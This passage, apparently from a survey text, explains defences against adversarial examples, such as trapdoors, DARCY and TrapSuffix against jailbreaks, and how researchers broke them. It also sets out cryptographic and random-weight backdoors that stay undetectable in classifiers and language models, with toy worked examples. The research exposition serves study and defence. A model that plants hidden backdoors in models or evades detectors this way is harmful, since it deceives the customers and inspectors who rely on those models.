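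An AUC of 0.02 means the adversarial examples nearly always looked less suspicious than clean images. A defender could catch them by also flagging images with unusually low similarity, but attackers could respond by aiming for average similarity.

The first attack used the same formula as an adaptive attack that Shan and colleagues had already tried without success, and Carlini could not explain why it had failed for them. Designers may fail to break their own defence because of how they tuned the attack rather than because the defence is strong.

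Carlini also showed that the attacker doesn't need to know the signature in advance. Anyone with the weights can run a standard attack on many images and average the resulting activations. Because the trapdoor catches these attacks so reliably, the average is a good estimate of the signature. A trapdoor therefore makes a poor secret key, since each attack it catches reveals some of the signature to an attacker who can read the activations.

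### Random sampling, and a second break

Carlini worked with Shan and colleagues before their paper went to print, and the final version includes two of his attacks and two countermeasures. The first countermeasure is to plant several trapdoors for each label, to cover more of the routes to it. The second is to compare only a random sample of the activations with the signature and to change the sample often, so that the attacker can't know which activations will be checked.

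They tested both measures on the digit network. An attacker who knew the trapdoor succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the original detector, and about 40% of the time when the detector sampled 5% of the activations. Extra trapdoors made little difference to this attacker's success. When the attacker had to estimate the signatures, the two measures together brought the success rate below 40%. Shan and colleagues call these results preliminary. A success rate near 40% offers little protection against an attacker who can tolerate setting off a few alarms.

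The following year, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues tested a version of the defence with random sampling on CIFAR10 in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021). They first confirmed that it still recognised ordinary FGSM attacks, with an AUC of 0.994. At a false alarm rate of 5%, their own attack succeeded every time, compared with the 2% success rate reported in the original evaluation. It changed each pixel by only 0.01, about a third of the limit in Carlini's test. Even with a threshold strict enough to reject half of all clean images, the attack worked more than 90% of the time. The defence's designers confirmed that the images evaded their detector.

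Earlier attacks on detectors usually combined two goals, a wrong label and no alarm, in one weighted sum. Bryniarski and colleagues argue that this wastes part of the small change an attacker can make to an image. For example, the search may keep making an image less likely to raise an alarm while the network still labels it correctly. Their method works on whichever goal the image doesn't yet meet, while trying not to undo progress on the other. It also defeated three unrelated detectors, so the weakness was not limited to trapdoors.

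This test gave the attacker access to the detector, which Shan and colleagues had assumed the defender could keep secret. It is also unclear whether the networks had several trapdoors per label. The test therefore doesn't show how well the full amended defence would work against an attacker who knows only the weights, though Carlini's signature estimates suggest that secrecy is a weak safeguard.

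### Why the lure failed

A trapdoor adds an easy route to the protected label but doesn't close the others. A standard attack takes the planted route because it reduces the loss fastest. Once the attacker also penalizes resemblance to the signature, the planted route is no longer the easiest. Cosine similarity changes smoothly as the image changes, so the attacker can use its gradient to move away from the signature.

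In the four-activation example, an image can get the protected label without resembling the signature. Suppose the network's score for that label is the sum of the first and fourth activations. The signature, (4, 3, 0, 0), scores 4. An image with activations (0, 1, 1, 5) scores 5, and its similarity to the signature is only 0.12, so it gets the label without raising an alarm. Shan and colleagues' digit network has 512 activations in the corresponding layer, so many more combinations lead to the same label.

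Sampling the activations at random doesn't close these routes either, because if an image's whole pattern of activations is unlike the signature, most samples of it will be too.

### A lure, a prohibition and a backdoor

The Taboo Trap of the previous section flags an input when its activations leave a permitted range, whereas a trapdoor detector flags one when its activations come close to a known pattern. Trapdoors seem better at catching subtle attacks. They caught at least 94% of CW attacks, while the Taboo Trap missed most successful DeepFool attacks, which also make small changes. This comparison is only rough, because the networks, attacks and false alarm rates all differed. Combining the two defences might not help much against an informed attacker, because an image whose activations look like those of ordinary images would pass both tests.

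Shan and colleagues took their method for training trapdoors from earlier work on malicious backdoors, in which an attacker adds a trigger to some training images and gives them all the same wrong label. Both methods produce the same kind of network, but they differ in who knows the trigger and who is meant to find it. A trapdoor works only if an attacker's search can find it, while a dishonest trainer wants a backdoor that no search by the customer will find.

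This similarity makes a trapdoored network risky to pass on. Only the detector stops people from misusing the pattern as a trigger, so if someone copies the network without the detector, anyone who knows the pattern has a backdoor. An inspector who found the pattern in the weights could not tell from them whether a defender or an attacker had put it there.

*HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defends a company's image classifier against a thief who sends it many images and trains a copy on its answers. The company replaces the classifier's final layer with one that still classifies normally, but whose answers plant a backdoor in any copy trained on them. A secret trigger then makes the copy give a label the company chose. In tests on four datasets, the trigger worked in 57% to 92% of attempts on the copies. The company can use it to show that a rival's network is a copy, or to make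 the copy fail. *Let Them Steal* (2026) takes a related approach for language models, trying to steer the thief's questions towards decoys during the theft.

### Trapdoor words

*A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) adapted trapdoors to text, to defend against attacks that search for a short phrase that makes a classifier mislabel almost any text containing it. For instance, adding "zoning zoombie" to "this movie is awesome" made one network classify the review as negative. The defence, DARCY, trains chosen words into the classifier as trapdoors and uses a small second network to recognise phrases that resemble them. It caught up to 99% of attacks, in most cases with false alarms on fewer than 2% of clean texts.

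Extra trapdoors helped here much more than they had with images. When each label had one trapdoor, an attacker who knew that trapdoors existed and built an imitation of the detector to avoid them cut detection to nearly zero. With ten or more per label, DARCY still caught over 98% of attacks. The phrase search tends to arrive at the same few phrases however it starts, so the attacker finds only some of the trapdoors. But when the attacker had the detector itself, detection fell sharply regardless of the number of trapdoors. In *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, Peng, He and colleagues (2024) later reduced the detection rate by at least 41 percentage points on one type of network and 91 on another.

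### Newer decoys

Some recent work uses trapdoors to protect training data. An attacker with white-box access to a face recogniser can try to reconstruct the face of someone in its training set by searching for a realistic image that the network confidently labels as that person. Liu and Chen (2024), in *Trap-MID*, plant patterns that produce the same confident label, so that the search finds a decoy instead of the real face. Shan and colleagues' trapdoors didn't work for this purpose. The attacks use image generators that favour natural-looking pictures, so Liu and Chen also train their patterns to be hard to tell from ordinary image content. They prove that more effective and more natural trapdoors make better decoys, but they don't guarantee that the search will always find a decoy.

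*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses trapdoors against jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a language model give answers its developers trained it to refuse. For some jailbreaks, attackers run an automated search for a string of apparent gibberish that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. TrapSuffix retrains the model so that this search drifts towards 100 secret trap tokens (words or pieces of words), which appear to bring the attacker closer to success but mostly lead to harmless answers. If a jailbreak does succeed, the defender can detect it by any trap tokens it contains.

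Du and colleagues report an average attack success rate of about 1%, down from 53% without a defence. (Their abstract gives "below 0.01%", apparently a misreading of the fraction 0.01 in their results.) This rate leaves out successful jailbreaks that the defender could trace. Across five attacks, three models and 100 harmful requests, 124 jailbreaks succeeded, of which 109 contained trap tokens and so were traceable. One attack method produced 91 of the 109. The defender could trace all of that method's jailbreaks, but only 18 of the 33 from the other four methods.

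A single trap token was enough to count a jailbreak as traced. Du and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the 80th percentile of ordinary prompts, which could flag up to one in five of them.

They also tried an attacker who knows all the trap tokens and avoids them. None of 25 attempts succeeded, and running the search for up to 4,000 steps didn't help. These tests covered one model and one attack, which had succeeded on only 28% of requests when the model had no defence. The attacker also used an existing search with a list of banned tokens, whereas Carlini broke the image trapdoors by changing the search's objective.

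## Backdoors locked with a digital signature

An attacker who can measure a network's activations can estimate a taboo or a trapdoor, but not the private key behind a digital signature. A signature is a number attached to a message. Only the holder of the private key can compute it, but anyone with the matching public key can check it, so a program can recognise valid signatures without containing the private key. Goldwasser and colleagues used this property to design a backdoor that can be added to any classifier. Even someone who finds the backdoor can't use it without the private key.

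### Train, Backdoor and Activate

Their definition of a backdoor involves three procedures. For a classifier with two possible answers, +1 and −1, these are:

- Train takes training data and returns an honest model h.
- Backdoor takes the same data and returns a model h̃ and a backdoor key.
- Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an altered input x′ such that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

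The double bars measure the size of the change, for instance by counting how many of the input's numbers differ, and γ is the largest change allowed. In the loan example, Train is the procedure the bank ordered, Backdoor is the one the outside company ran, and Activate is the "profile-cleaning" service that turns a refusal into an approval.

This definition doesn't require secrecy. A model that openly reversed its decision whenever the requested amount ended in 99 cents would more or less satisfy it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore define further properties that a backdoor can have. A backdoor is black-box or white-box undetectable if no fast inspector with that kind of access can tell Backdoor's models from Train's noticeably better than chance. It is non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs doesn't help someone who lacks the key make new ones.

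White-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability, since anyone who has the weights can also run queries. Non-replicability is independent of both, as their constructions show:

| Construction | Black-box undetectable | White-box undetectable | Non-replicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | Yes | No | No |
| Digital signature | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tampered random weights (next section) | Yes | Yes | No |

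Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can have all three properties.

The exact definition of non-replicability compares two attackers who both hold the complete model. One of them can also send inputs of their choice to the key holder and get the triggered versions back. Each tries to produce two nearby inputs that the model classifies differently. The backdoor is non-replicable if access to the key holder raises the chance of success by at most a negligible amount. The definition has to be comparative because most classifiers have ordinary adversarial examples, which an attacker may find without any help. The attacker also can't submit a triggered input they received, since they could otherwise succeed by pairing it with a slightly different input.

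### A checksum in the last digits

A checksum is a simple calculation on a string of digits whose result has to match an expected value, like the one that catches typing errors in credit card numbers. In an invented example for the bank, the company picks three secret digits, 7, 2 and 9. The backdoor opens if the two cents digits in each of three amounts on the application add up to numbers ending in 7, 2 and 9 respectively.

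| Amount | Original | Sum of cents digits | Secret digit | Altered | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested loan | $24,316.58 | 13 | 7 | $24,316.52 | 7 |
| Income | $41,250.73 | 10 | 2 | $41,250.75 | 12 |
| Savings | $8,904.16 | 7 | 9 | $8,904.18 | 9 |

No amount changes by more than six cents, and the model approves the loan. Three digits are too few for the check, because a random application has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing it. A bank that tested 5,000 old applications would open the backdoor about five times by accident.

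The formal version uses the signs of the input numbers rather than their last digits. It divides the inputs into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits. Each bit determines whether its group must contain an odd or an even number of non-negative inputs. Flipping one sign is enough to correct a group, so Activate changes at most n inputs, plus one more whose sign selects the output.

Any given input passes by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If n is 100, a tester who sends a billion billion queries has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of opening the backdoor. Until that happens, every answer matches the original model's. This argument doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

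The check can be part of the network. A unit that outputs 1 when x + y is at least 2, and 0 otherwise, computes "x and y" for inputs of 0 or 1. Similar units compute "or" and "not", and together they can carry out any logical calculation. The backdoored network runs the original network and the check side by side, and a final switch selects which result to output.

A checksum is easy to copy. Anyone who knows the rule and sees one altered application can add up the digits, read off 7, 2 and 9, and alter any other application to match. Someone who reads the network also finds the secret digits written into it. The company's customers could soon use the digits to resell the service.

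### Replacing the checksum with a signature

With a signature, the right digits are different for every application, and working them out requires a private key that isn't in the network. RSA, a widely used signature method, works even with small numbers. The company chooses two primes, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. It puts the public key, 33 and 3, into the network and keeps the private key, 7. The keys work together because raising a whole number to the 7th power and then cubing the result doesn't change its remainder on division by 33.

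Suppose the message is the remainder when the whole-dollar amount of the loan is divided by 33. For $24,316, this is 28. The company computes 28⁷, divides it by 33, and gets a remainder of 19. The customer then requests $24,316.19. The checker in the network cubes 19 to get 6,859, divides that by 33, and approves the loan because the remainder is 28, the same as the message.

A rival who sees this application might try 19 cents on a loan of $18,500. The remainder is 20, so the check fails and the model treats the application normally. The correct number of cents is 26, but computing it requires the private key.

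With numbers this small, the rival could try every value or work out the private key by factoring 33. Real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long, which makes both attacks impractical. The toy message is also too crude, because $24,349 leaves the same remainder, so 19 cents works for that amount too. Real schemes compute the message with a hash function, which condenses data of any length into a short string so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result.

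In the general construction, an input has three parts: w, which holds most of the data, a single bit y, and n bits σ where a signature can go. The backdoored model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

Activate sets y to select the desired output, signs w and y together, and writes the signature into σ. The signature has to cover y. Van Harskamp (2025) points out in *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models* that if it covered only w, anyone with one triggered input could change y to make another that gives the opposite output.

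The input also needs enough room to hold the signature. A signature made with Ed25519, a common modern method, is 512 bits long, or about 154 decimal digits. A photograph has plenty of room for that, but a loan application with a handful of amounts doesn't have that many digits to spare, so the bank example is more an illustration of the idea than a practical attack.

### Why testing the model finds nothing

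According to the formula, h and h̃ give different answers only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who finds such an input without having the private key has therefore forged a signature.

Goldwasser and colleagues turn this into a proof by relying on the standard security requirement for signatures, that no polynomial-time method can forge one with more than negligible probability. A forger with only the public key could train an honest model, attach the checker, let the tester query the result, and search the queries for a valid signature. If the tester had a 1% chance of finding a difference, the forger would have a 1% chance of success, and the signature scheme would be insecure.

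A tester who never sends a valid signature gets exactly the answers that h would give. If the bank tries both models on 10,000 old applications, they make the same mistakes on the same applicants. If it searches for adversarial examples, it will find only those that h already had. This is an obstacle to certifying that a model is robust, which a later section covers.

The argument for non-replicability is similar. Signature schemes must resist forgery even by someone who has seen signatures on many messages of their choice, so seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone sign a new one. An attacker could still find an ordinary adversarial example, but could have done so without the triggered inputs. To prove this, Goldwasser and colleagues imagine an attacker who swaps the model's public key for their own and generates all the triggered inputs they want.

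### What someone who reads the network can see

Someone who inspects the network can see that it contains a signature checker. Michael Kim, one of Goldwasser's co-authors, told Quanta Magazine that in the simplest version the checker might be a separate piece of Python code next to the network. A loan classifier has no legitimate use for one. The inspector can't use the backdoor, because the code contains only the public key, but they can refuse the model or remove the checker.

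Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make the checker look more like a normal network. They use a signature scheme based on lattices, whose check consists mostly of sums and remainders, and fit it into four layers:

1. The first layer multiplies every bit of the message by every bit of the signature.
2. The second adds up these products with fixed weights and applies a sine function. Because a sine wave repeats at regular intervals, its value shows whether the sum leaves the right remainder.
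3. The third tests whether each result is close enough to zero.
4. The fourth checks that all of them passed.

This adds no depth to a network that already has four or more layers. But Goldwasser and colleagues could not prove that it hides the checker, and an inspector might well wonder why part of an image classifier uses sine functions.

Van Harskamp tried a similar disguise in a master's thesis at Radboud University, using TinyBERT, a small language model that here scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. One version had an openly visible RSA signature checker. The other used a signature scheme called Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar, which relies mainly on multiplying matrices, and implemented both the checker and the hash function as neural networks. Importing a software package for the scheme's unusual arithmetic would have looked suspicious, so van Harskamp used a table of 65,536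 precomputed products.

The thesis reports these average running times:

| Model | Time |
|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 0.49 seconds |
| With the visible RSA checker | 0.46 seconds |
| With the disguised checker | 3.24 seconds |

The thesis gives the number of sentence pairs as 10 in one place and 100 in another. The visible checker can't really have made the model faster, so any delay it added was too small to measure. The disguised checker made the model more than six times slower, and the hash network alone took 2.22 seconds. Van Harskamp expects the delay to matter less in larger models. Accuracy on normal inputs stays the same by design, because the original model still processes them.

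The hash network that helps disguise the backdoor may also have weakened its security. Van Harskamp took the network from a 2007 paper and found that certain values made its output become zero, which made collisions easy to construct. The thesis excludes those values, but there is no proof that it excludes every value that causes this problem. If someone can find two messages with the same hash, a signature for one also works for the other, and the backdoor is no longer non-replicable.

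A person who reads the input can see the trigger in both versions. The RSA signature adds 256 characters of apparent gibberish to the text, and the other version's signature adds 192 characters, or 96 emoji.

Program obfuscation might hide the checker better. Zamir told Quanta that an obfuscated program could still look suspicious but would give the trainer plausible deniability. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses obfuscation and claims white-box undetectability, but it compares the backdoored models with honest models that also contain obfuscated code.

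### Models that customers can only query

Many customers send queries to a service and never receive the model's weights. They can't see the checker, so a dishonest trainer needs only black-box undetectability to hide the backdoor from them. The same applies to outside evaluators with only black-box access.

But a company that runs a model on its own servers hardly needs a backdoor, because it can change any of the model's answers before sending them out. The backdoor is more useful to a supplier or employee who trains a model for someone else to run. The operator then has the weights, and a single engineer who looks through them could spot the checker. Van Harskamp concludes that these backdoors seriously threaten virtually any model, provided nobody looks at its structure and weights. A company that buys a model because it has no machine learning experts could easily fail to look.

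The attacker does need to be able to edit the model. Many known backdoors only require slipping mislabelled examples into the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that mislabelled examples can't install a backdoor whose trigger rule is this hard to learn. If training on labelled examples could install the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. So an attacker can't use this method to install a rule that nobody can learn efficiently.

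Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker fine-tuned each model on examples that included 10,000 triggers. When the rule was that the number in one secret position had to be at least 512, the attacker's models followed it on new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy. Defenders who trained on the same number of labelled examples recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides did no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples. The theorem assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggered inputs, which may be hard to get before an attack.

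### A signature hidden in a photograph

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra built the signature backdoor for image classifiers in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*. They write a message and its signature into the lowest-order bit of selected pixel values, which changes each value by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. The message includes the image's correct label so that the checker can ensure the output is wrong.

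Tests of the backdoor used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR10 and on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. A valid signature cut accuracy from 92.3% to 0.8% on CIFAR10 and from 80.1% to 1.0% on ImageNet. When the message and signature were in the wrong place, accuracy stayed normal.

A single wrong pixel disables the trigger, so the attacker must supply the exact pixel values that reach the model. Resizing or compressing the image on the way would probably destroy the signature. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits so that a message survives some damage, could make a trigger more robust.

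Checking signatures also takes time. Ngo and colleagues used both Ed25519 and Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Dilithium2 signatures are 2,420 bytes long, too long for a CIFAR10 image. On ImageNet, extracting and checking one took up to 25.8 times as long as running the classifier. The published algorithm does this for every image, whether or not it contains a signature. A customer who compared the model's speed with that of similar models could become suspicious without seeing any weights. The definition of black-box undetectability covers only the model's answers, not how long they take.

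### Watermarks, logins and leak tracing

The same checker can serve a model's owner. Ngo and colleagues propose three uses:

- Watermarking. The owner assigns secret, deliberately wrong labels to 100 images. The model gives these labels only when the images come with valid signatures, which the owner can demonstrate to an auditor.
- User authentication. The model gives correct answers only to users with a valid key and scrambles the answers for everyone else.
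- Leak tracing. Each user gets a copy of the model that responds to the test images with its own set of labels, so a leaked copy shows whose it was.

| Use | What they measured | CIFAR10, right secret | CIFAR10, wrong secret | ImageNet, right secret | ImageNet, wrong secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | Secret labels matched | 100% | 14% | 100% | 0% |
| User authentication | Ordinary accuracy | 92.26% | 9.91% | 80.11% | 0.09% |
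| Leak tracing, 100 users | Labels matched, on average | 100% | 10.04% | 100% | 0.10% |

The figures for wrong secrets are close to what random guessing would give with 10 or 1,000 categories. In the leak-tracing test on CIFAR10, the closest match between one user's copy and another user's labels was 23%, also about what chance would produce among 9,900 such pairs. These results follow almost directly from the design, so they mainly confirm that the software works.

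The watermark is meant for cases where someone steals the model, for instance with malware or through an insider. Ngo and colleagues prove that it survives any change to the classifier, but the proof holds only if the thief leaves the checker alone. A thief who has the whole model can remove the watermark by deleting the checker. The researchers acknowledge that their schemes strictly require black-box access, and that the watermark doesn't carry over to a copy trained on the model's answers.

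In the login scheme, users send their secret key with each query, so whoever runs the model learns it. A digital signature is meant to let the user keep the key private and send only the signature. A service could also check a user's identity before running the model, as websites do.

Signatures can also protect a model's users. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a 2020 design by Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody in which genuine inputs carry signatures that the classifier checks. An attacker who alters an input can't produce a valid signature for the altered version. This works only where a trusted source, such as a camera with its own key, can sign the inputs.

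*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, describes a mark of ownership that doesn't depend on hiding the weights. The trainer keeps a secret input for which the model's output is unusually close to its output for an input of all zeros. Anyone shown the secret input can verify this with two queries, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody but the trainer can find such an input efficiently, even with all the weights. Showing the input gives it away, so repeated use would need a zero-knowledge proof, which proves that someone knows a secret without revealing it.

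The guarantee covers forgery but not removal, so a thief might still be able to damage the mark by altering the weights. It also applies only to networks whose first layer consists of random weights that training never changes. The trainer needs no separate checker, because the secret lies in how those weights were chosen.

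## Backdoors hidden in the random weights

Anyone who reads a network's weights can spot a signature checker, because an honestly trained network wouldn't contain one. A dishonest trainer can avoid this by hiding the backdoor in the network's random numbers instead of adding a component. Training starts from random numbers, and some methods leave many of them in the finished network. If the trainer draws these numbers from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction, the finished network has the same architecture and the same kind of weights as an honestly trained one.

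Goldwasser and colleagues constructed two backdoors of this kind in 2022. In both, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random number generator. A cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the right program on the right data would therefore not rule out a backdoor. The proof would also have to cover the source of the random numbers, which the customer could supply. That may work when the trainer only provides computing power, but it is harder when the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise.

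### Cosine networks

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced a method called random Fourier features in 2007. It uses a network with one hidden layer, in which each unit computes a "feature" of the input:

φ(x) = cos(2π(g · x + b))

Here x is the input, a list of d numbers. The list g contains d random numbers from the standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and b is a random number between 0 and 1. The product g · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Training sets only a weight w for each feature and leaves g and b unchanged. The network outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x).

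The dishonest trainer picks a secret list of numbers, the key k, and draws every g so that g · k is very close to a half-integer such as −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. In an invented example with d = 4, the key is (1, 0, 2, 0):

| Random weights g | g · k |
|---|---|
| (0.3, −1.1, 0.6, 0.9) | 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5 |
| (−1.3, 0.2, 0.4, −0.5) | −1.3 + 0.8 = −0.5 |
| (0.9, 1.4, −0.2, 0.1) | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |

Each of the twelve weights could easily have come from a bell curve. But adding the key to an input changes g · x by a half-integer in every unit, which shifts each cosine by an odd number of half-turns and reverses its sign. For example, if the three features are 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5, and the output weights are 1, 2 and 1, the weighted sum is 0.7. Adding the key changes the features to −0.8, 0.3 and −0.5 and the sum to −0.7, so the answer flips.

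The backdoor works whatever the output weights are, so it survives even if the customer insists on a training routine designed to resist adversarial examples. The products are only approximately half-integers, so a sum extremely close to zero might not flip. The proof therefore assumes that training leaves a small margin around zero. The key can also be sparse, with most of its entries equal to zero. In theory, the construction allows a key that changes only ten of 10,000 inputs.

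### Learning With Errors and its continuous form

You can picture each list g as a point in d-dimensional space. Honest points form a round cloud. Backdoored points lie on thin, evenly spaced parallel layers, which researchers call "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are visible only from the right angle, and from other angles the points look like a round cloud. The inspector doesn't know the right angle, and in hundreds of dimensions there are far too many to try.

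Finding out whether such layers exist is a version of a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). CLWE comes from Learning With Errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. Much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers is now based on LWE.

In LWE, someone holds a secret list of whole numbers s and publishes many random lists a. With each a, they also publish the remainder when a · s plus a small random error is divided by some number q. If q is 17, s is (3, 5) and a is (2, 4), then a · s is 26, which leaves a remainder of 9, so with the error the published value might be 8 or 10. The task is to recover s, or just to tell the published values from random ones. Ordinary algebra would recover s from a few of these equations if they had no errors, but combining equations also combines their errors, which grow until they hide the answer.

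CLWE replaces the whole numbers with Gaussian ones. The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of d Gaussian numbers. Either every z is a random number between 0 and 1, or

z = γ(y · s) + e (mod 1),

where s is a secret direction of length 1, e is a small Gaussian error, and "mod 1" keeps only the part after the decimal point. The number γ sets how closely the layers are packed. The solver has to decide which case it is. The backdoored weights correspond to lists y whose z is close to 0.5, with the key equal to γ times s.

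Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed in 2021 that if γ is at least of order √d and the errors aren't too small, CLWE is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices. This is a worst-case guarantee, because an algorithm that solved random instances of CLWE would also solve the hardest lattice instances.

Goldwasser and colleagues argue that an inspector who could recognise backdoored networks could also be used to tell plain Gaussian lists from layered ones. Someone with a pile of lists of unknown kind could use them as the weights g, train the output weights in the usual way, and show the network to the inspector. The inspector's verdict would reveal which kind of pile it was. Having the training data would not help the inspector, since the person with the pile could supply that too.

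### ReLU networks and Sparse PCA

The other 2022 construction uses ReLU units, which compute g · x and replace negative results with zero. The weights g are again random and fixed. The network adds up the units' outputs and compares the total with a threshold. Training adjusts only this threshold.

Honest weights have variance 1 in every direction. The dishonest trainer picks a secret sparse direction v, of length 1, and draws weights whose variance is 1 + θ along v and 1 in every perpendicular direction. Adding a multiple λ of v to the input triggers the backdoor by making g · x vary more from unit to unit. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the average output is about 0.4 times the standard deviation of g · x and rises with it.

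In an invented example, an input of length 10 is perpendicular to v, λ is 5, θ is 3, and the network has 1,000 units:

| Input and network | Standard deviation of g · x | Expected total output |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input, either network | 10.0 | 3,989 |
| Triggered input, honest network | 11.2 | 4,460 |
| Triggered input, backdoored network | 14.1 | 5,642 |

If the threshold is 5,000, the trigger changes the backdoored network's answer and leaves the honest one's alone.

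Detecting the extra variance is a problem called Sparse PCA, after principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The solver must tell whether t lists of d numbers come from a standard Gaussian distribution or from one with extra variance θ along an unknown direction that has only k non-zero entries. That direction stands out when θ is large, but when θ is small, other directions have just as much variance by chance. A solver with unlimited time could check every set of k entries, but for d = 1,000 and k = 30 there are about 10⁵⁷ sets. Researchers believe no fast method works when k is at most about √d and θ is much smaller than k√(log d / t).

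The evidence for this belief comes from another problem, planted clique. A coin toss decides whether each pair among a million people are friends. Chance alone produces groups of at most a few dozen people who are all friends with each other. Someone then secretly picks 500 people and makes them all friends. This group is far too large to have arisen by chance, yet nobody knows a fast way to find it, or even to tell that it is there. The conjecture is that no fast method exists for any planted group much smaller than the square root of the population, which here is 1,000. A fast algorithm for Sparse PCA would disprove the conjecture.

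The evidence that this backdoor is undetectable is weaker than for the cosine network. It relies on the assumption that planted clique is hard on average for random graphs, which isn't derived from the hardness of any worst-case problem. The inspector's advantage also only has to approach zero as the network grows, and may do so too slowly to be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

### What the key is worth

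Even an undetectable backdoor is useless if people without the key can do the same things. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, which Andrej Bogdanov, Alon Rosen and Neekon Vafa published in July 2026, introduces a measure called backdoor strength. It compares the best adversarial examples an outsider can find in polynomial time with those the key provides. A strength above 1 means the key holder's examples are better.

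The cosine backdoor fails by this measure. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa say its strength is below 1, and credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation. They don't give the argument, but the formula for the features suggests one. If you change an input by a random amount of length r, the correlation between its old and new features is about exp(−2π²r²). For r = 0.5 this is 0.7%, so the new features are almost unrelated to the old ones. Unless the classifier has learned from other examples nearby, its answer is then close to random, and a few attempts should flip it. A key with ten non-zero entries has length 6.3, which is more than twelve times the length of that random change.

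Goldwasser and colleagues argued that the backdoor needs much smaller changes than natural adversarial examples do. They based this on general results about classifiers in many dimensions, which give a distance of about √d, but cosine networks can be far more sensitive than that. The key therefore doesn't give the trainer a power that others lack, though it has practical advantages. It flips the classification of every input with the same change, and a buyer can use it without ever seeing the network. Nobody seems to have worked out how strong the backdoor is in the ReLU construction.

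### Statistical undetectability in deep networks

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa designed a backdoor with provable strength for networks of many layers. Unlike the other backdoors, it lets the key holder change the input substantially while hardly changing the output, so two distant inputs collide. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, in which a slight change to the input changes the output a lot.

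Collisions can matter when a system compares outputs, for instance to decide whether two photographs show the same thing. But the key's holder can only add a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s, or a multiple of it, to the input, so they can't choose the second photograph freely. They also can't use the key to turn a refused loan into an approved one. The researchers leave open whether stronger kinds of control are possible.

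The network has to meet three constraints:

- The first layer is a table of random Gaussian weights that turns n inputs into a smaller number m, and training never changes it. Random tables like this roughly preserve the distances between inputs, so engineers already use them to compress data.
- The later layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. This rules out the ordinary ReLU, which maps all negative values to zero, though a "leaky" version that shrinks them is allowed. It also rules out later layers that compress, so the network can't end in ten scores like a digit classifier.
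- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like pixel values.

The trainer picks a secret pattern z of n signs and draws each row of the first layer so that its product with z is almost zero. For the pattern (+1, −1, −1, +1), the row (0.8, −0.5, 1.1, −0.2) gives 0.8 + 0.5 − 1.1 − 0.2 = 0. Adding z to any input then barely changes the first layer's output, and the later layers can't magnify the difference much.

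This is so hard to detect because honest tables contain such patterns too, and the dishonest trainer differs only in knowing one. There are 2ⁿ sign patterns, and the chance that any given one brings all m products within a small distance of zero shrinks roughly as the m-th power of that distance. At a distance of about 2^(−n/m), the number of patterns offsets the small chance that each one works, so an honest table typically has a few that do.

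Choosing the pattern first slightly favours tables with many working patterns. Most of the proof shows that the number of working patterns varies little from table to table. The statistical distance between honest and backdoored networks is therefore about √(m/n). This distance is the largest possible difference between the two in how often any test gives a particular verdict.

The strength is about 2^(n/m), divided by √(nm) and by the distortion of the later layers. Suppose n is 10,000 and m is 100. Leaving out constants and logarithms:

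- The distance is √(100/10,000) = 0.1. An inspector with unlimited computing power who sees one network guesses correctly at most 55% of the time.
- The factor 2^(n/m) is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Dividing by √(nm) = 1,000 leaves about 10²⁷, before the division by the later layers' distortion.

More compression improves both figures. It also discards more information about the input, which limits how far a trainer can go.

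A distance of 0.1 is far from negligible, and a fast test that adds up the squares of all the first-layer weights comes close to the best possible result. In the example, an honest table has an expected total of 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,414. A backdoored table has almost no variation along z, which lowers the expected total by about 100. That difference is too small to detect reliably in a single network. But across about 800 networks from the same dishonest trainer, each with a fresh table, the expected gap in the combined total is two standard deviations. The guarantee therefore suits one important model better than a long series of releases.

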